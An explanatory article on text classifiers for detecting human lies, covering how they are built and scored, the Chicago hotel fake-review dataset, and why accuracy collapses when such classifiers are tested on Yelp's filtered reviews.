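# Text classifiers for human lies and why they fail on new kinds of lies

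## What is a text classifier for lies, and how is its accuracy measured?

A text classifier for lies is a program that labels a written or transcribed statement as truthful or deceptive. Psychologists and computer scientists have built such programs since the early 2000s for hotel reviews, court testimony, opinion essays and chat from online games. The program uses only the words, not the speaker's voice or face, and usually cannot check facts. Many of these classifiers do well on new texts from the dataset they were trained on but worse on other kinds of text, sometimes no better than chance. Researchers disagree about how much worse, partly because of differences in what they measured and how.

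The case for automating lie detection is that people do it badly. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges and found that people tell lies from truths correctly about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judges recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies. Researchers call this tendency to believe what others say truth bias.

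### Deception and factual error

Deception is communication meant to make someone believe what the communicator believes to be false, so a true statement can be deceptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example in which John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she also had a date with Valentino the night before. Mary has tried to deceive John, but on the traditional definition she has not lied, because a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false.

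It works the other way round too. Someone who sincerely reports that the enemy has weapons, when the enemy has none, is wrong and has deceived nobody. (The essay datasets of Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, follow this belief-based definition strictly.)

Lie classification differs from fact-checking, which compares a claim with the facts. A lie classifier has to infer the author's state of mind from the wording of a text, and it's an open question whether the wording carries enough information for that.

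### From labelled statements to a verdict

Researchers build a classifier by collecting labeled statements, turning each statement into numbers, fitting a model to those numbers, and testing the model.

The datasets vary widely in size, text length and share of deceptive texts. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) merged fourteen public English datasets, the smallest with 121 statements from court trials and the largest with 118,125 online reviews. A text is a single sentence of about nine words in one dataset, while in another it is everything one player posted during a game of Mafia, nearly 4,700 words on average. Deceptive texts make up 5 percent of one dataset and 80 percent of another. Each dataset comes from a domain, which is a combination of topic, text form, population and lie type, such as an invented review, a false opinion, a denied crime or a bluff in a game.

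For the step from words to numbers, take an invented statement: "Honestly, I was at home because the car broke down."

The oldest method counts cues. A cue is a measurable property of a text that researchers think differs between lies and truths, such as the rate of first-person pronouns. The standard tool is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that uses a dictionary to sort words into grammatical and psychological categories and calculates the percentage of a text's words in each category. The statement about the car has ten words and one of them is "I", so it scores 10 percent on first-person singular pronouns. A list of these percentages then represents the text.

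Other researchers drop the categories and count the words themselves. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words: "car" is a 1-gram and "broke down" a 2-gram. The researcher lists every n-gram in the training texts and records how often each one occurs in a given text. Common words such as "the" would swamp everything else, so most researchers weight the counts by TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). In its plain form:

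weight = (occurrences of the n-gram in this text) × log(N / number of texts that contain it)

Here N is the number of texts in the dataset. With natural logarithms, a word in all 1,000 texts of a dataset gets a weight of 0, and a word in only ten of them gets a weight of 4.6 for each occurrence.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes for a word or a text. Similar meanings get similar lists. "The car broke down" and "my vehicle wouldn't start" have similar embeddings even though they share no words. Embeddings are hard to interpret, since nobody can say what, for example, the 212th number stands for. Embeddings and n-grams also retain information about a text's topic, much of which LIWC percentages discard. This difference matters little as long as the topic stays the same.

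Logistic regression is the simplest of the common models. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the numbers that represent the text, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the training texts' labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep one rare word from determining the prediction by itself.

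In a made-up example, the x's are word counts and fitting gave "honestly" a weight of +1.2, "I" −0.4 and "because" −0.3, with b and all other weights at zero. For the statement about the car, z = 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the probability is 0.62, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the label is deceptive. Removing "honestly" lowers z to −0.7 and the probability to 0.33, so the label changes to truthful, and neither label depends on whether the car broke down.

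A basic support vector machine uses the same kind of weighted sum but sets the weights differently. Fitting finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the deceptive and truthful training texts, so the texts nearest the boundary determine its position.

A transformer is a neural network in which each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, depends on the words around it. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa are already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune them by training them further on labelled examples of one task, which adjusts both the embeddings and how the model chooses a label. Velutharambath and Klinger fine-tuned a RoBERTa with 125 million adjustable parameters, in six passes through each training set. A few hundred or a few thousand statements are too few to determine that many parameters, so the model relies heavily on its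 earlier training. It is also flexible enough to learn almost any regularity that separates the two labels, even one unrelated to lying.

### Where the labels come from

To build a classifier for lies, researchers need ground truth, which is evidence from outside the text for labelling it truthful or deceptive. They can't just pay people to read and label the texts, as they could for angry and friendly emails, because people are poor at spotting lies. In their meta-analysis, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) distinguish four grades of ground truth.

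The best labels for lies and truths come from studies in which the experimenter knows what happened and can check each statement against it. For example, a participant describes an object or a video that the experimenter also has, or commits a mock crime on instruction and then denies it. Only about 12 percent of the reports in the meta-analysis used labels that could be checked this way.

In the most common arrangement, at 38 percent, the experimenter tells participants whether to lie or tell the truth and labels their statements accordingly, but cannot check the labels. In one of the datasets in UNIDECOR, people in the United States and India wrote short essays about abortion, the death penalty and their best friend, some of them honest and some deliberately false. The researchers don't know whether the participants followed the instructions. A participant asked to invent a friendship may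 well describe a real one with the name changed, and Loconte and colleagues point to evidence that people build lies out of true experiences and slip false details into honest accounts.

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly infer the label, truthful or deceptive. The inference has good support when it rests on a plausible proxy. For example, a researcher may label a defendant's denial deceptive because a court convicted the defendant. But courts make mistakes, and a guilty defendant also says many true things on the stand.

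A weak proxy label has hardly any evidence behind it. For example, annotators may read the statements and mark the ones that sound like lies to them. A classifier that fits such labels perfectly has reproduced people's ideas of what a lie sounds like, but may still fail to detect lies. About a quarter of the reports used inferred labels, which include both plausible and weak proxies.

Researchers can't always insist on labels verified against the truth, because the lies that experimenters can verify are mostly ones they asked participants to tell, with little at stake. When people tell the kinds of lies that concern courts and review sites, nobody is in a position to record the truth.

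### Three ways to test a classifier

Testing a model on its training texts measures memorization, and few researchers in this field still do it. Most use one of three other procedures.

The simplest test uses a hold-out set. The researcher sets aside a random portion of the dataset, perhaps a fifth, fits the model on the rest, and scores it on the portion set aside. The score indicates whether the pattern the model learned holds for other texts collected in the same way. On small datasets, the score is noisy. A fifth of the 121 trial statements is about 24, so one statement changes the accuracy by about four percentage points.

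Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data because every example contributes to the accuracy estimate. The researcher splits the dataset into equal parts, often ten, fits the model on all but one, and tests it on the one left out. This is repeated until each part has been the test set once, and the score is the average over all rounds. With 1,600 reviews and ten parts, each round fits the model on 1,440 reviews and tests it on 160. If the researcher tries fifty versions of the model and publishes the best average, that score is partly luck. Testing on a separate hold-out set, left untouched until the end, guards against this.

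Both procedures yield in-domain accuracy, the accuracy on held-out texts from the training dataset. Neither can expose a confound, which is a property that differs between the truthful and the deceptive texts for reasons unrelated to lying. If the truthful statements in a dataset came from spoken interviews and the deceptive ones from a web form, a classifier can score very well by telling speech from typing. Random splitting doesn't help, because the training and test parts both contain the same difference. Similarly, if one person wrote twenty of the fake reviews, some will land in the training part and some in the test part, and the classifier can use the writer's habits to predict the label. Some designs prevent this by having each person write both kinds of text, as in one UNIDECOR dataset where every participant supplied seven true sentences and seven false ones.

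The third procedure is to train the model on one dataset, the source, and test it on another, the target. A confound that exists only in the source doesn't help the model on the target, so the score is closer to what a user would get on unlabelled texts. Only 24 percent of the models that Loconte and colleagues catalogued were tested this way.

Cross-domain accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on texts from a different domain than the ones it was trained on. The training and test texts usually differ in several ways at once (topic, length, population, type of lie, how the texts were labeled), so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which difference caused it. A high score isn't conclusive either, because two datasets that got their fake reviews from the same crowdsourcing site may share a confound. A different dataset is also not always a different domain. Two sets of hotel reviews can be very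 similar, while hotel reviews and court testimony have almost nothing in common, so an average over all tests on "another dataset" mixes easy transfers with hard ones.

### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Four counts describe the result of any test. True positives (tp) are lies that the classifier labels deceptive, and false negatives (fn) are lies that it labels truthful. False positives (fp) are truths that it labels deceptive, and true negatives (tn) are truths that it labels truthful. The usual measures follow from these:

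- accuracy = (tp + tn) / (tp + fp + fn + tn)
- precision = tp / (tp + fp)
- recall = tp / (tp + fn)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn)

Accuracy is the share of all the classifier's labels that are right. Precision is the share of texts labeled as lies that really are lies, and recall is the share of lies that the classifier labels as lies. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low.

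F1 has a trap in it. Consider a constant guess, a trivial classifier that gives every text the same label, here "deceptive". Let p be the share of deceptive texts among N texts. The constant guess catches every lie, so tp = pN and fn = 0, and it accuses every honest writer, so fp = (1 − p)N. Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2pN / (2pN + (1 − p)N) = 2p / (1 + p)

On a balanced dataset, where half the texts are positive (p = 0.5), a classifier that labels every text positive regardless of its content gets an F1 of 0.67. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that when a classifier has no information about the individual texts, labelling all of them positive gives the highest expected F1.

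On average, human judges catch 47 percent of lies and recognise 61 percent of truths. Judges with these averages would get the following scores on a set of 100 lies and 100 truths.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 (deceptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 54% | 55% | 47% | 0.51 |
| Always "deceptive" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Always "truthful" | 50% | undefined | 0% | 0 |

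People who can detect lies slightly better than chance get a clearly lower F1 score than a rule that labels every statement a lie, even though the rule can't distinguish lies from truths. On a balanced dataset, this rule gets an F1 of about 0.67, so a classifier with an F1 of 0.65 does worse than the rule, though its score may look like a modest success.

The baseline F1 score, which a classifier would get by always answering "deceptive", rises with the share of lies in the dataset. It is 0.89 for a UNIDECOR dataset of statements from the television game Box of Lies, where 80 percent of the texts are deceptive, and 0.10 for the dataset of messages from the negotiation game Diplomacy, where about 5 percent are lies. On the Diplomacy messages, a classifier can instead get a high accuracy by always answering "truthful", which is right about 95 percent of the time. The RoBERTa model that Velutharambath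 and Klinger fine-tuned on these messages had an accuracy of 0.95 but caught no lies, so its F1 on the deceptive label was 0.

F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. Some researchers therefore compute F1 for each label and average the two scores, which they call macro F1. The constant guess then gets 0.33 on a balanced dataset, the average of 0.67 and 0. A score labeled only "F1" in a results table could be either version, and the difference is large enough to reverse a conclusion.

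A classifier's precision can fall outside the laboratory if lies are rarer there. On a dataset that is half lies, a classifier that labels 75 percent of lies and 75 percent of truths correctly is right in three of every four accusations. If only 5 percent of statements are lies, the same classifier's precision falls to about 14 percent, so about six of every seven accusations are against honest people.

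AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the cut-off or the share of lies. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one, with ties counted as half. Giving every text the same score yields an AUC of 0.5 on any dataset, and a perfect ranking yields 1. AUC can stay fairly high on a target dataset even when accuracy drops sharply. For example, if every target text scores above the cut-off set on the source dataset, the classifier calls them all deceptive, even though it may still rank most of the lies above most of the truths. A new cut-off would fix this, but choosing one requires labelled texts from the target dataset.

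## How did classifiers reach about 90 percent accuracy on fake hotel reviews?

Researchers have studied fake reviews more than any other kind of lie, and much of that work goes back to one dataset. Ott, Choi and colleagues (*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, 2011) collected 800 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them fake, and built a classifier that labelled 89.8 percent of them correctly.

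They wanted to catch what they called deceptive opinion spam, meaning invented reviews written to sound authentic. (Advertisements posted as reviews are also spam, but readers can spot and ignore them.) To do this, they needed a good set of reviews known to be real or fake, which was hard to get. In 2008 Jindal and Liu had treated duplicate reviews as the fakes, but plagiarism software can already find duplicates, and a copied review is probably unlike one that someone has carefully invented. Yoo and Gretzel had compared real and fake hotel reviews in 2009, but they had only 82 in total.

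### The 800 reviews

Ott and colleagues paid people to write fake reviews. They took the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews on the travel site TripAdvisor and posted 20 jobs for each hotel on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Each job gave the hotel's name and website and asked the worker to imagine working in its marketing department, for a boss who wanted a fake customer review that sounded realistic and made the hotel look good. Workers had to live in the United States, and they got one dollar and had up to thirty minutes to write the review. Each worker could write only one, so a classifier couldn't score well by recognising the habits of someone who had written many.

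The researchers rejected reviews that were unintelligible, copied, about the wrong hotel or shorter than 150 characters. They took about two weeks to collect 400 acceptable reviews, which averaged 116 words. Nearly 12 percent arrived less than a minute after the worker accepted the job, including one of 114 words that took five seconds. Ott and colleagues suspect that these workers wrote their reviews before accepting the job, to get around the time limit.

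The truthful reviews came from TripAdvisor, where the researchers downloaded all 6,977 reviews of the same 20 hotels. They removed 3,130 with fewer than five stars, 41 in other languages, 75 that were too short and 1,607 by first-time reviewers, who they thought were more likely to post spam. They then picked 20 per hotel from the remaining 2,124, matching the spread of lengths among the fakes. They had chosen popular hotels as a precaution against fake reviews, since one fake does little for a hotel that already has hundreds of reviews.

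This design removes several easy clues, because both halves of the dataset praise the same hotels at about the same length. But the truthful reviews come from people who had posted on TripAdvisor before, and the fakes come from paid workers on Mechanical Turk, so the halves differ in author and platform as well as honesty. The researchers also labeled the two halves on different evidence. They had commissioned the fakes, but they inferred from the filters above that the TripAdvisor reviews were truthful.

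### How people did

The researchers first tried to recruit human judges on Mechanical Turk too, but some workers seemed to click at random. They used three undergraduate volunteers instead, who each read the 160 reviews of four randomly chosen hotels. Half of the reviews were fake.

The students got 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 percent right, and only the first did significantly better than chance. All three showed truth bias. The second student called fewer than 12 percent of the reviews fake and so caught only 19 percent of the fakes. On F1 for the deceptive label, the three scored 0.49, 0.30 and 0.44, all below the 0.67 they would have scored by calling every review deceptive. They also hardly agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

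Ott and colleagues tested whether the three student judges did badly because they were reluctant to call reviews fake. The researchers combined the judges' answers, counting a review as fake if any one of the students had called it fake. This rule labelled about the right share of reviews as fake and caught 61 percent of the fakes, but its accuracy was still only 60.6 percent. Truth bias, the tendency to assume that people are honest, therefore explains the kind of mistakes the students made better than it explains the number.

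### Three approaches to the same texts

Each of the three automated approaches started from a different idea of what a fake review is.

One idea was that fake reviews belong to a different genre from real ones. Linguists had found that informative writing, such as news reports, has more nouns, adjectives and prepositions, while imaginative writing, such as fiction, has more verbs, adverbs and pronouns. A program tagged each word with its part of speech, and the classifier used the frequencies of the tags as its input. This input included how often a review used pronouns, for example, but no information about the review's topic.

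The second approach came from psychology. If lying leaves traces of emotion or of distance from one's own words, LIWC's categories might pick them up. The researchers used the 2007 version, which sorted nearly 4,500 keywords into 80 categories, and gave the classifier one input for each category.

In the third approach, the researchers treated the task like any other sorting of texts by content and counted n-grams, or runs of consecutive words. They used three sets: single words, runs of one or two words, and runs of up to three words. They lowercased the text but otherwise left the words unchanged, so "room" and "rooms" counted separately.

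They trained linear support vector machines on all three kinds of input. For the n-grams they also tried naive Bayes, a method that fits one model of word sequences to the truthful training reviews and another to the fakes. A new review gets the label c with the highest value of

P(c) × P(review | c)

where P(c) is the share of reviews with that label and P(review | c) is the probability of the review's words under that label's model. With equal numbers of truths and fakes, P(c) is the same for both and drops out. The label then depends only on which model finds the text more probable.

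The researchers tested the classifiers with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the reviews by hotel. Each fold held all 40 reviews for each of four hotels, so a classifier trained on 640 reviews of sixteen hotels and then labelled 160 reviews of four hotels that weren't in its training data. This is stricter than a random split because facts about a particular hotel's lobby or pool can't carry over from training to test. The researchers chose each model's settings by cross-validation within the training folds, so the test reviews didn't influence that choice.

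| Input | Model | Accuracy | Truths recognised | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Support vector machine | 73.0% | 68.5% | 77.5% |
| LIWC categories | Support vector machine | 76.8% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| Single words | Support vector machine | 88.4% | 86.5% | 90.3% |
| Single words | Naive Bayes | 88.4% | 83.5% | 93.3% |
| Runs of up to two words | Support vector machine | 89.6% | 89.0% | 90.3% |
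| Runs of up to two words | Naive Bayes | 88.9% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| Runs of up to three words | Support vector machine | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Runs of up to three words | Naive Bayes | 87.6% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| LIWC plus runs of up to two words | Support vector machine | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

LIWC contributed almost nothing to the famous figure in the last row. The combined model classified 718 of the 800 reviews correctly, and the model with n-grams alone got 717 right. Nearly all of the gain came from using the words themselves as features. Single words beat the LIWC categories by more than eleven percentage points, and longer runs of words added about one more.

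Even the part-of-speech classifier did better than most of the students on the reviews the students had read. The comparison is a little unfair, since the classifiers had learned from 640 labelled examples and the students were untrained. Still, a simple program can clearly find differences between the two halves of the dataset that ordinary readers mostly miss.

These accuracies are all in-domain. Each test used reviews of hotels that were not in the training data, but the city, star rating, review site and pool of paid writers were the same.

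### The words that gave the fakes away

One advantage of a linear model is that anyone can read its weights. The combined model's weights strongly associated truthful reviews with "bathroom", "location", "floor", "small" and "on", as well as the dollar sign, parentheses and dashes. They associated fake reviews with "I", "my", "husband", "vacation", "business", "experience" and "luxury".

Ott and colleagues see a pattern in this. Truthful reviewers describe the place, and in particular how its space is arranged. Fake reviewers write about things outside the hotel, such as who they travelled with and why. Ott and colleagues print one review of each kind, both of the James Chicago, to show the difficulty. The fake one opens with a husband and an anniversary and goes on to capitals and double exclamation marks, while the truthful one praises the modern rooms and the walk to the sights. (The truthful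 one is also the one that contains the word "honestly".)

Ott and colleagues explain the pattern with reality monitoring, a theory from memory research that says memories of real events contain more sensory and spatial detail than memories of imagined ones. Someone who has stayed in a room remembers that the bathroom was small. Someone who has only looked at the website has to make up the stay, and inventing a husband who came along is easier than inventing the layout of the room. They also cite work by the psychologist Aldert Vrij and others suggesting that liars have trouble including spatial detail in their lies.

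The part-of-speech weights mostly fit this account, and they are the basis for the paper's link between fake reviews and imaginative writing. Possessive pronouns such as "my" were the strongest sign of a fake. Personal pronouns were also a sign, and both kinds are more common in fiction. Prepositions and conjunctions such as "and", which are more common in informative writing, were signs of a truthful review. Superlative adjectives were an exception, because they are usually more common in informative writing but were a strong sign of a fake. Ott and colleagues attribute this to exaggeration, which is common in deceptive writing even if it isn't in fiction.

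Some of the weights look much more specific to Chicago hotels. "Chicago" topped the combined model's list of words for fakes, and "Hilton" was on the list too. A worker who has been given a hotel's name and website will tend to use the name and the city, whereas a guest writing on the hotel's own TripAdvisor page has less need to. Three of the 20 hotels have "Hilton" in their names, according to the description of *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022), the published version of the dataset, so the word could help a little even on hotels the classifier hadn't seen, but it would be of little use on reviews of restaurants in Boston.

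Two other findings contradicted earlier research on lying. Psychologists had linked lies with more negative emotion words and fewer uses of "I", supposedly because liars distance themselves from what they say. The fake reviewers used more positive words, fewer negative ones and more "I". Ott and colleagues think the emotion words differed because the workers had to praise the hotel. They guess that the workers used "I" more to stress their own presence and make the stay believable. They conclude that a detector has to take the context and the liar's motive into account rather than rely on a universal list of cues. If they are right, the same cue can point towards lying in one dataset and towards honesty in another, so a classifier trained on one may fail on the other.

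### From praise to complaints

People also write fake reviews to damage a competitor. To study these, Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2013), in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, built a second dataset of 400 truthful and 400 fake negative reviews of the same 20 hotels. The fakes again came from Mechanical Turk, but the truthful reviews came from Expedia, Hotels.com, Orbitz, Priceline, TripAdvisor and Yelp. N-gram classifiers were again far more accurate than human judges.

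The second dataset also allowed an early transfer test, since researchers could now train a classifier on positive reviews and test it on negative ones, or the reverse, with the same city and hotels. Ott, Cardie and Hancock used both datasets to study how sentiment and deception interact, and presented their findings as initial results that called for more work.

The weights from 2011 suggest where such a transfer should have problems. In the LIWC model, negative emotion words counted towards "truthful", because the five-star reviews that mentioned something unpleasant were mostly by real guests. Nearly every complaint contains negative words, so this weight would push honest and fake complaints alike towards "truthful". It could also be wrong for complaints, since a writer who wants to harm a hotel has good reason to use many such words. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a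 review of research on deceptive writing, similarly states that fake hotel reviews probably had more positive words because they were promotional, and that the pattern would plausibly not hold for negative reviews. Other weights, such as those on "husband" and "bathroom", have no obvious connection with sentiment and might still work on complaints.

Researchers were already wary of this kind of mismatch before the negative dataset appeared. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) applied a classifier trained on reviews of the 20 hotels to several review sites, but tested only five-star reviews of Chicago hotels to avoid texts too unlike the training data in sentiment or topic. It noted that people have different motives for faking praise and faking complaints. Because the training reviews didn't represent Chicago hotel reviews in general, the researchers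 used 400 reviews from each site, which they treated as truthful, to estimate how often the classifier would recognise a truthful review on that site.

### The dataset's later use

The two datasets together hold 1,600 reviews, are free to use, and come already split into the original cross-validation folds. This makes it easy to compare a new method with earlier ones, and many researchers have done so. There was little room left for improvement, but Feng and colleagues raised accuracy on the positive reviews to 91.2 percent by adding the grammatical structure of phrases.

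In a meta-analysis, Loconte and colleagues found that 74 of 289 reports, about a quarter, used the hotel reviews. The next most common dataset, of courtroom testimony, appeared in 24. Much of what researchers know about automated lie detection therefore depends on reviews of 20 hotels in one city. Loconte and colleagues also warn that accuracies on the hotel dataset may be too high, because its truthful and fake reviews come from different sources.

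## Do classifiers trained on paid-for fake reviews recognise fake reviews on real sites?

The classifiers that reached 90 percent accuracy were trained on fake reviews that researchers had bought for a dollar each and that nobody posted. People who write fake reviews for a living, or for their own business, may write differently. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) describes a classifier trained on the paid-for hotel reviews and tested on reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious. It was right between 52.7 and 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

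What this result means depends on what Yelp's filter catches, and Yelp keeps that secret.

### What a filtered review is

Since 2005, Yelp has run an automatic filter over its reviews and moved the suspicious ones to a separate list, which the public can still read. PhocusWire's *How one user review site filters out dodgy content* reports that business pages show only reviews by "established users", and that Yelp keeps refining the filter, so the reviews on display may change from one day to the next.

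A filtered review is therefore one that an unknown program flagged as suspicious on a particular day, and a classifier trained on these labels learns to copy that program. The labels are weak ground truth because nobody outside Yelp knows what evidence the program used or whether the reviewer ever visited the business. Yelp accepts that its filter catches some genuine reviews, and the filter presumably misses some fakes.

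A dataset that Amazon released in 2018 has a similar problem. Amazon described the reviews as non-compliant with its policies, which left it unclear whether anyone had shown them to be false or only found them suspicious. Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020) therefore chose not to use the dataset in *Fake opinion detection*.

### Training and testing on Yelp

Before trying any transfer, Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether n-grams could separate filtered from displayed reviews when the training and test texts both came from Yelp. They collected 5,678 reviews of 85 hotels and 58,517 reviews of 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. Yelp had filtered about 14 percent of the reviews in each set.

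They used linear support vector machines and five-fold cross-validation, as Ott and colleagues had, and dropped displayed reviews at random until there were as many displayed reviews as filtered ones. For the closest comparison, they kept only four- and five-star reviews of popular businesses, which left 416 filtered hotel reviews. They also ran their own program on the paid-for dataset to rule out software differences as the cause of any gap in results.

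| Reviews | Accuracy, single words | Accuracy, runs of up to two words |
|---|---|---|
| Paid-for fakes and TripAdvisor reviews | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| Yelp, popular hotels, 4–5 stars | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Yelp, restaurants, 4–5 stars | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Yelp, all hotels | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Yelp, all restaurants | 66.9% | 67.8% |

The often-quoted comparison of 68 with 90 percent is about right. For hotels, the gap is 20 points when classifiers use single words and 24 when they use longer runs of words. Adding LIWC categories, parts of speech or grammatical structure hardly changed the results.

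The F1 scores look even weaker. The single-word classifier scored 0.71 on the filtered reviews of popular hotels, and guessing "deceptive" every time would have scored 0.67. When Mukherjee and colleagues kept filtered reviews at their natural share of 14 percent, the classifier's F1 fell to 0.32, compared with 0.25 for guessing "deceptive" every time.

### Comparing the words

Mukherjee and colleagues suspected that Yelp's filtered reviews simply use much the same words as the displayed ones. To measure this, they merged all the fakes in a dataset into one long text and all the other reviews into another, and calculated how often each word occurs in each. Let F(w) be the probability of the word w in the fakes and N(w) its probability in the non-fakes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

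KL(F‖N) = Σ F(w) × log₂(F(w) / N(w))

with the sum running over all words. A word that makes up 0.4 percent of the fakes and 0.1 percent of the non-fakes adds 0.004 × log₂ 4 = 0.008. Swapping F and N gives a different total, because each word then counts in proportion to its frequency in the non-fakes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric. It compares both distributions with their average M = ½(F + N):

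JS = ½ KL(F‖M) + ½ KL(N‖M)

The measure of difference between the two word distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. It was 0.274 for the paid-for dataset, but only 0.125 for the comparable Yelp hotel reviews and 0.105 for the restaurant reviews.

The datasets also differed in KL divergence, which is asymmetric. KL(F‖N) and KL(N‖F) were nearly equal for the paid-for dataset, at 1.01 and 1.10, but were 2.06 and 0.93 for the popular Yelp hotels. About 70 percent of the difference between the two Yelp values came from 200 words, most of which were more common in the filtered reviews. In the full hotel data, these words included "us", "price", "feel", "nice" and "deal".

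Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the Mechanical Turk workers wrote poor fakes because they knew little about the hotels and had little reason to care. They also conclude that the people Yelp caught imitated genuine reviews well but overused a few words in trying to sound convincing.

The numbers support this less firmly than it may seem. If half of the filtered reviews were genuine, their presence would at least halve the Jensen–Shannon divergence, even if the fake ones were not skilful imitations. Some of the word frequencies are also hard to believe. The reported probability of "we" in the paid-for fakes works out at about five occurrences in 400 reviews, so there may have been an error in processing the text. The gap in accuracy doesn't depend on these frequencies, since the rerun on the paid-for dataset came close to the original result.

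### Training on paid-for fakes, testing on Yelp

To test transfer, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a classifier on the original 800 hotel reviews and tested it on four- and five-star Yelp reviews of the same 20 hotels. Accuracy was 52.8 percent with single words and 53.1 percent with longer runs of words.

They then replaced the truthful TripAdvisor reviews in the training data with 400 displayed Yelp reviews, so that the truthful reviews in training and test came from the same site. That raised accuracy only to between 54.5 and 54.9 percent. On Yelp reviews of other hotels, the same training data gave about 53 percent. (The precision and recall reported for these tests imply slightly higher accuracies on an exactly balanced test set, up to 58 percent, which is still far below 89.)

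The classifiers caught only 31 to 35 percent of the filtered reviews, and most of their errors were filtered reviews labelled truthful. This could be due to a confound, because a classifier that has learned to distinguish Mechanical Turk text from review-site text will label most of the test data truthful when all of it comes from a review site.

### What the reviewers did

Five measures of reviewers' behaviour worked much better than the words. Mukherjee and colleagues called everyone with a filtered review in the data a spammer and compared them with the other reviewers:

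- Three quarters of the spammers had posted six or more reviews in a single day. Ninety percent of the others had never posted more than three.
- For 85 percent of the spammers, more than four in five of their reviews gave four or five stars.
- Spammers wrote shorter reviews. Of the other reviewers, 92 percent averaged more than 200 words.
- Most spammers' ratings were far from other people's ratings of the same business, by 2.5 stars or more on average for about 80 percent of them.
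- Spammers repeated themselves more, measured by the two most similar reviews each person had written.

With these five numbers and no n-grams, accuracy was 83.2 percent for hotels and 82.8 percent for restaurants. Adding n-grams raised it to 84.8 and 86.1 percent. Removing review length from the combined model lowered accuracy by four or five points, while removing posting rate, the most obvious sign of a spammer, lowered it by less than two.

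Mukherjee and colleagues infer that Yelp's filter probably uses behaviour. They also take the strong link between odd behaviour and filtering as evidence that most of the labels are right, but the first inference weakens this evidence. If Yelp filters reviews because the reviewers behave oddly, odd behaviour will predict filtering even when the reviews are honest, and the 86 percent measures how well the researchers reconstructed the filter.

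Kamerer, in *Understanding the Yelp review filter*, also found that properties of the reviewer strongly predicted whether Yelp filtered a review, while properties of the review itself had no relation to filtering. He compared filtered and visible reviews of restaurants and religious organisations. Yelp was much more likely to filter occasional, isolated reviewers than prolific ones, and the occasional reviewers can include honest customers who join to post a single review.

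### Different lies or bad labels?

Either the paid-for fakes differ from real ones, or Yelp's labels are poor. A rough calculation can test whether poor labels would be enough on their own. Suppose that a classifier recognises 89 percent of fake and 89 percent of genuine reviews, that every displayed review is genuine, and that a share s of the filtered reviews is fake. On a balanced test set, its accuracy measured against Yelp's labels would be

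0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × (0.89s + 0.11(1 − s)) = 0.50 + 0.39s

If 46 percent of the reviews Yelp filtered are fake, a classifier with 89 percent accuracy would score about 68 percent against Yelp's labels. Classifiers trained on Yelp reviews did score 68 percent, so noisy labels could explain the whole drop from 89. But if paid-for fakes resemble real ones, a classifier trained on them should then also score 68 percent on Yelp, and it scored about 54. For noisy labels alone to explain 54 percent, only about one in ten filtered reviews could be fake.

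Bad labels could still explain both results if the classifiers trained on Yelp had learned something other than deception, such as the style of people who rarely post. The Yelp data don't rule this out. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need fake reviews from other kinds of writers, or labels that don't come from a filter.

### Reviews by people who know the business

Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, asked insiders to write fake reviews. Two employees from each of seven hotels each wrote ten positive reviews of their own hotel and ten negative reviews of its biggest local competitor, 280 in all. Waiters and cooks wrote 120 positive reviews of their restaurants, and 15 doctors wrote 32 positive reviews of themselves. The researchers also bought 200 fake restaurant reviews and 200 fake doctor reviews on Mechanical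 Turk and collected customers' reviews from websites.

On the hotel reviews, a classifier using single words distinguished customers' reviews from paid workers' fakes with 81.8 percent accuracy, and from employees' fakes with 79.9 percent. It also distinguished the employees' fakes from the paid workers' with 76.2 percent accuracy. Both groups were lying, so the differences it picked up there had to do with who the writers were. Li and colleagues didn't measure how well a classifier trained on one group's fakes recognises the other's.

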